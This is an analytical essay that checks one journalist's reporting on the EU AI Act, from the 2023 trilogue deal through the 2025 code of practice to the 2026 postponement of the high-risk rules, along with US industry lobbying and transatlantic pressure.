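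European and American interests became harder to separate in February 2024, when Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft's president said that the talks had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, pointed out that Mistral had been lobbying for looser rules during the same period. The partnership weakens the argument that sparing Mistral would help Europe compete with the Americans, though the overlap doesn't prove that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, since it had its own reasons to want lighter duties. Benifei, quoted in PYMNTS's *EU*, called the lobbying by companies like Mistral "legitimate but strong" and said the deal showed that the Parliament had been right to resist it.

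### The compromise and the deal

The Commission tried to break the deadlock with a text that dropped the words "foundation models". Under this text, developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models would have to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce compared with what Parliament wants" and thought the chances of a delay into 2024 were "pretty high". He added that the European elections in June would make 2024 a bad year for careful lawmaking.

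Negotiators reached a deal twelve days after his essay. They met on Wednesday 6 December and talked for 22 hours before taking a break, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They resumed on Friday and finished that night.

Meyer was wrong about both the timing and what would hold up the talks. Fortune (2023) carried a report, citing people familiar with the talks, that delegates had agreed on controls for generative AI by early Thursday while biometric surveillance was still in dispute. He had been closer in June, when he warned that governments would have their own ideas about police use of AI. The election deadline that made him pessimistic probably helped, since negotiators knew the consequences of failure.

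The description "weak sauce" has proved more accurate. In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Meyer (2023) reported that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT would need technical documentation and detailed summaries of their training content. Models with systemic risks would also have to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and meet rules on cybersecurity and energy efficiency. These requirements go well beyond the Commission's compromise as Meyer had described it. But the Parliament gave up its demand that every developer of a foundation model assess the risks to society before release. The final law requires this only of developers of the most powerful models.

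### The critics of the deal

Meyer gave most of his December essay to critics of the result. From industry he quoted Daniel Castro, co-author of the 2018 argument for reforming the GDPR and then vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Meyer noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple fund the ITIF. Castro wanted legislators to pause until they understood what they were regulating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include several of the same companies, complained that the EU had sacrificed "future-proof" legislation for a quick deal.

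The AI Act had been under discussion since April 2021, and The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* counted it among the most diligent lawmaking processes ever. But Castro's complaint that the EU was too quick is fair for the rules on large models. The Commission had assessed the likely costs and benefits of its 2021 proposal, which contained no such rules, and the negotiators settled the final version within weeks, partly in an all-night session. Meyer's complaint that the EU was too slow is right about other parts of the law.

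The test for systemic risk shows what can go wrong. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that part of the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of learned values multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

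6 × 280 billion values × 6 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25

A model of that size would only just exceed the threshold. As developers learn to get better results from less computation, dangerous models may fall below it and harmless ones may rise above it. The legislators foresaw this, so the Commission can change the threshold and can also place a model in the class because of its capabilities.

The CCIA also predicted that strict duties would slow innovation and cause "an exodus of European AI companies". Meyer contrasted this with the view of Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs. She thought the provisions for smaller firms would strengthen European start-ups. These provisions include regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under official supervision. Meyer also reported in the same issue that Mistral had just raised €385 million at a valuation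 of $2 billion. This suggests that the prospect of strict duties had not deterred Mistral's investors, though one funding round can't settle the question.

Consumer and digital rights groups thought the law was too weak. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) objected that companies could still use emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools. If the technology is too intrusive or unreliable for employers to use on staff, it is hard to see why shops should be free to use it on customers. BEUC also complained that virtual assistants would be "basically unregulated". That is an exaggeration in the case of ChatGPT, which has to identify itself as AI and runs on models whose developers have their own duties under the law, but most chatbots are not covered by the high-risk rules.

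The CCIA welcomed a provision that would let developers show that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk. BEUC had attacked the same idea in June because companies would be judging their own products and could exempt themselves from the main duties.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, was most worried about the police. The Parliament had voted in June to ban all live facial recognition in public spaces. The negotiators allowed it for purposes such as finding suspects and preventing terrorist attacks, and EDRi complained that the EU was legalising the practice for the first time. That claim is legally debatable, since no EU-wide ban existed before and the Act does narrow what police forces may do. The practical objection is stronger, because the police have to scan every face in a crowd to find one suspect, so even a narrow exception requires cameras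 and software that can watch everybody. EDRi also criticised exemptions for police, migration and national security authorities that use high-risk AI, often on people who are poorly placed to complain.

### Meyer's summary of the finished law

The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Meyer (2024) summarised it the same day in *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*. He finished by asking readers, without giving his own answer, whether the law struck the right balance between safety and innovation and whether it would put Europe at a disadvantage.

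Most of the summary is accurate. Meyer listed all eight practices that the Act originally banned and correctly explained that it places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. He rightly wrote only that GPT-4 "may already" be one of these. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it had used, though outside estimates put it at about twice the Act's threshold.

His worst mistake concerns open-source models. After explaining that developers must publish a summary of their training content and comply with copyright law, he wrote that there was "an exception here" for fully open-source models such as Meta's Llama, unless they were extremely powerful. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties:

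- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements, not the last two, so Meyer had the exception the wrong way round. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, ties the exception to the public release of a model's learned values and details of its design and use. The distinction makes sense because this information doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on. A novelist who wonders whether an open model has learned from her books would conclude from Meyer's account that its developer owes her no information, but the developer has to publish the summary.

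Llama was a doubtful example anyway, because the exception requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely, but Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Meyer wrote that penalties for non-compliance would go up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, whichever is higher. This is the correct maximum, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that it applies only to banned practices. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving misleading information to the authorities up to €7.5 million or 1%. Under a separate provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine GPAI developers up to €15 million or 3%. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would therefore face at most €300 million for breaking the GPAI rules, compared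 with €700 million under Meyer's summary.

The general rules cap fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but the article on GPAI developers has no such clause. In theory, a start-up that builds its own model could be fined €15 million even if that was far more than 3% of its sales, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

Meyer also left out the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, the one ChatGPT's users are most likely to notice. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on how companies should meet this duty.

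Meyer's timetable was roughly right. He expected the law to take effect in stages between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first bans applied from February 2025. The last stage was originally due in August 2027, according to the European Commission.

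## Would Europe soften its rules under pressure from industry and Washington?

Europe did soften the AI Act. Its largest concession came in 2026, when the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a delay that both European and American companies had sought. In early 2025, Meyer's sources had warned that the Commission would weaken the duties for GPAI models to please President Trump. Those duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the final code of practice restored some of what critics had said was missing.

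### Companies that wanted rules, but different ones

In May 2023 the EU was negotiating the Data Act, which gives people and businesses access to the data that their connected devices generate. A farmer, for example, can have a tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop. Meyer (2023), in *European tech leaders are speaking out against the new EU Data Act*, found American technology companies' dislike of the bill unsurprising, since legislators wanted to rein them in, but reported that European companies were now objecting too. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP had signed a letter asking the Commission to "pause and rethink" the law. They wanted to be able to refuse requests for data where trade secrets, cybersecurity, health or safety were at risk.

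The Commission answered that companies shouldn't use trade secrets as an excuse not to share data. Meyer expected "particularly feverish lobbying" in the trilogue, since it was the last chance to change the law. Negotiators reached a deal the next month, without a pause. The companies won a limited right to withhold data if revealing a trade secret would very probably do them serious economic damage. SAP had defended fixed-term contracts for cloud services, but customers can now leave a provider on two months' notice.

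AI developers were in a more awkward position because some were publicly asking for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate to regulate AI and proposed a federal agency to license and audit models (Fortune, 2025). The next day Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, credited Altman with admitting that badly designed rules might suit only big companies like his. Meyer added that Europe's open-source developers and some legal experts had the same worry about the AI Act, fearing that its risk assessments might be too much for small firms.

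Eight days after the hearing, Altman said OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He called the draft "overregulating" and said he had heard it would "get pulled back". Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

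Altman's positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can want licences for the most dangerous models and still object to other duties in the Parliament's draft. Meyer wrote that month in an essay for Fortune (2023) that big technology companies' lobbyists particularly disliked the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. But OpenAI was asking for an American licensing system that nobody had drafted while it resisted a European law that was nearly finished.

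### What the companies asked of Washington

Two years later, OpenAI wanted much less regulation at home too. Trump had ordered officials to write an "AI Action Plan", and they invited proposals. In *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, Meyer (2025) recalled that Altman "has begged for AI regulation many times". Now the company wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and set up a voluntary partnership instead. Companies would have an incentive to join because membership would make government contracts easier to get. Meyer thought this showed "no small degree of chutzpah".

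Meyer did accept that OpenAI had a real problem. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had counted 741 pending state bills on AI, many of them overlapping. A company operating nationwide would have to comply with every one that passed.

Four days later, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared four companies' proposals. The companies disagreed most about a Biden-era rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import but exempted eighteen close allies.

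| Company | Regulation and testing | Chip exports | Other requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No federal law; a voluntary partnership that overrides state laws | Exempt more countries from the limits | A copyright exemption for AI training |
| Google | One national framework that overrides state laws; federal rules only for specific uses | Opposed the rule as a burden on American cloud companies | A privacy exemption for publicly available information |
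| Microsoft | Full proposal not yet public | Exempt more countries, but enforce the security rules for data centres abroad | None yet public |
| Anthropic | A strong role for government bodies in testing models for security risks | Tighten the limits, and stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027 |

OpenAI asked for protection from state laws in return for letting the government test its models, which it had already agreed to do. Meyer pointed out that most of the leading companies had made the same promise to the Biden administration.

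Google's proposals affected Europe most directly. Google wanted Washington to oppose foreign laws that would make companies reveal trade secrets, and to establish that only a company's home government should examine its models in depth. The AI Act lets the Commission examine any general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever its developer is based.

Meyer made one legal slip in these articles. He wrote that the AI Act lets rightsholders opt out of having their works used for training. That right comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and the AI Act requires GPAI developers to have a policy for respecting it. So repealing the AI Act, as some of its opponents would like, would leave the opt-out in place.

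Altman moved further from his 2023 support for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told Congress that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. He later asked legislators to fund more testing but not to require companies to get approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

People have kept making the argument about small companies through every change of position. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI argued that consistent federal rules would "level the playing field for start-ups". In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who thought that safety rules could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat", because established companies can more easily afford the staff, monitoring technology and review committees. Both arguments can be right, because fifty different state laws are hard on a start-up, and so is one demanding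 law unless it exempts small developers.

### Meyer's view of AI safety

On 30 May 2023, after Altman and other AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Meyer (2023) responded in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. On whether the risk exists, he wrote, "Maybe it does, though I remain skeptical." He was "a lot more worried" that AI would harm society gradually, as he believed social media had done. He also suspected that the statement's vagueness appealed to the company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing.

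He objected to the signatories' motives and to the attention the subject took from propaganda and bias, but he offered no argument that extinction is unlikely. The point about motives is plausible for chief executives. It doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google and could criticise the industry freely, or the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who told Meyer he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, explained its brevity more simply, saying that people lose the main message of a long text and object to small details.

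Meyer was sceptical, but he did not oppose regulation. Two weeks earlier he had reported a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity, and admitted to "mixed feelings". He was glad that people were listening to experts, but he feared that a moral panic would produce bad laws. He still wanted legislators to act quickly on AI's other problems.

In June, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) described two more positions that Meyer considered extreme. He had asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, whether today's AI had any good uses, and found her entirely dismissive. He was equally unimpressed with the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible and, in Meyer's view, caricatured anyone who urged caution. Meyer hoped for a "nuanced middle ground" but thought it would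 be very difficult to find.

Meyer's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) collects other people's conflicting objections to a proposed six-month pause in AI development, so it does not belong in this list of opinions.

### London, Washington and Brussels in February 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that Britain appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

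The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. Meyer did well to check this against its record, and found that it had also studied how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias, and had offered grants for such work. But he wrongly inferred that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research fund for that problem.

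He was also too pessimistic about its American counterpart. News organisations reported on 19 February that the government was about to dismiss up to 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for" because most of its staff were new and easy to dismiss. In March he reported as fact that mass firings had gutted it.

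Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. The government eventually chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and FedScoop reported that the institute would continue much of the same work, including tests for threats to national security. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had hinted at this outcome in a hearing that Meyer quoted, where he praised NIST and recommended a "light-touch model" based on standards.

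Europe seemed to be holding out. On 21 February Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or technology rules he considered unfair to American companies. Meyer (2025), in *Europe refuses to back down on regulating U.S. Big Tech*, quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promising that the EU would "respond swiftly and decisively" to defend its right to regulate. The British legislator Beeban Kidron called the threat "economic machismo". Meyer himself thought parts of the threat looked like "an assault on Europe's right to live under its own values and norms".

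Part of Trump's complaint predated his presidency. Joe Biden had also opposed taxes on digital services, which fall mostly on American companies because they dominate the market. Meyer explained this fairly, but his headline was bolder than his evidence. A spokesman can sound defiant without consequence, and the EU had not yet had to choose between keeping a rule and avoiding a tariff.

### The code of practice

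According to some of the AI Act's negotiators, the first such choice concerned the code of practice, a technical document that independent experts were still drafting. Article 55 of the Act, on systemic risk, doesn't list the risks that developers have to assess, but the code would.

Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traced how the list of systemic risks shrank. In the first draft, developers were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that threatened democratic values. Both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third, published in March 2025, mentioned risks to democracy and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration", and its summary said developers "may choose" to assess them.

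On 25 March, current and former legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said that narrowing a law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic". They warned that a developer with extreme political positions could distort European elections if these tests became voluntary. Meyer published the full letter.

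Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Meyer that the United States was applying pressure but that it would be naive to try to satisfy Trump, "because it would never be enough". Benifei had no direct evidence that this pressure had changed the draft. He had met the AI Office's experts the day before and expected improvements. Meyer was less sure, and ended his short signed item in Nusca's newsletter *Will European lawmakers give in to Trump's AI pressure?* with "Let's see about that."

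The letter had a strong legal basis, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But Meyer left out the part of the definition that best supports the third draft, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, cheap model can also discriminate against job applicants, so a developer could argue that discrimination belongs under the Act's rules for recruitment software.

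On 28 March, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* (Meyer, 2025) reported a second attack, in which groups representing publishers, journalists, record companies and film producers said that "no code would be better" than the third draft. The draft fully protected only one way of refusing AI training, a file called robots.txt in which a website's operator asks automated scrapers to stay away. Companies often ignore the file, and it doesn't help a musician whose song appears on somebody else's site. The draft also asked developers only for "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites, and no longer required them to disclose how they handled rightsholders' requests.

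The Commission replied to both groups that the code was a compromise and that it would judge the final version. Neither article quoted OpenAI, Google or any other company that would have to follow the code, so readers learned little about why anyone wanted the code to be lighter.

American officials and companies made that case elsewhere. Vance had warned in Paris that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake" for Europe. OpenAI wanted Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from slowing American progress with their laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025) that "whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world." He argued that copyright law should not hold American developers back when China would ignore it.

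The argument that regulation gives Chinese companies an advantage applies better to American law than to European law. The AI Act also binds Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so it gives them no advantage there. The Act could still slow an American developer outside Europe if the company has to delay a model worldwide to comply.

### What Europe gave up

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code's examples include discrimination and risks to democratic processes. Benifei's optimism was partly justified, because developers have to consider discrimination, though they may conclude that their models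 pose no systemic risk of that kind. The code's priorities are largely the reverse of Meyer's in 2023, when he worried more about bias than about catastrophe.

Rightsholders gained less. Signatories must respect robots.txt and other common machine-readable signals, and must keep their scrapers off sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. But the code only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Many of the same groups rejected the result, and their complaint about transparency is still valid.

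OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it complies.

The larger retreat began that same month, when more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The heads of Siemens and SAP, who had signed the letter against the Data Act, called for a more thorough revision. Regnier, the spokesman who had promised to defend Europe's autonomy, ruled out any pause. Less than five months later, the Commission used its Digital Omnibus to propose a pause for high-risk systems.

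The EU adopted the omnibus's changes to the AI Act in 2026. The changes delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. Job applicants rejected by AI systems will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. Legislators also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

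American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European causes are enough to explain it. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a September 2024 report for the Commission, before Trump's re-election.

Benifei's warning about appeasement has held up best. In December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed the delay, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European companies, including SAP, Siemens and Mistral, in retaliation for EU digital rules. The dispute was mostly about online platforms, not the AI Act, but the concession had clearly not ended the pressure from Washington.

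The legislators' warning about elections is harder to judge, because the Commission could not enforce the GPAI rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw one and impose fines, but it has had these powers for only four months, which is a short time for such cases. Italy's Garante took twenty months after banning ChatGPT to decide to fine OpenAI. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules.
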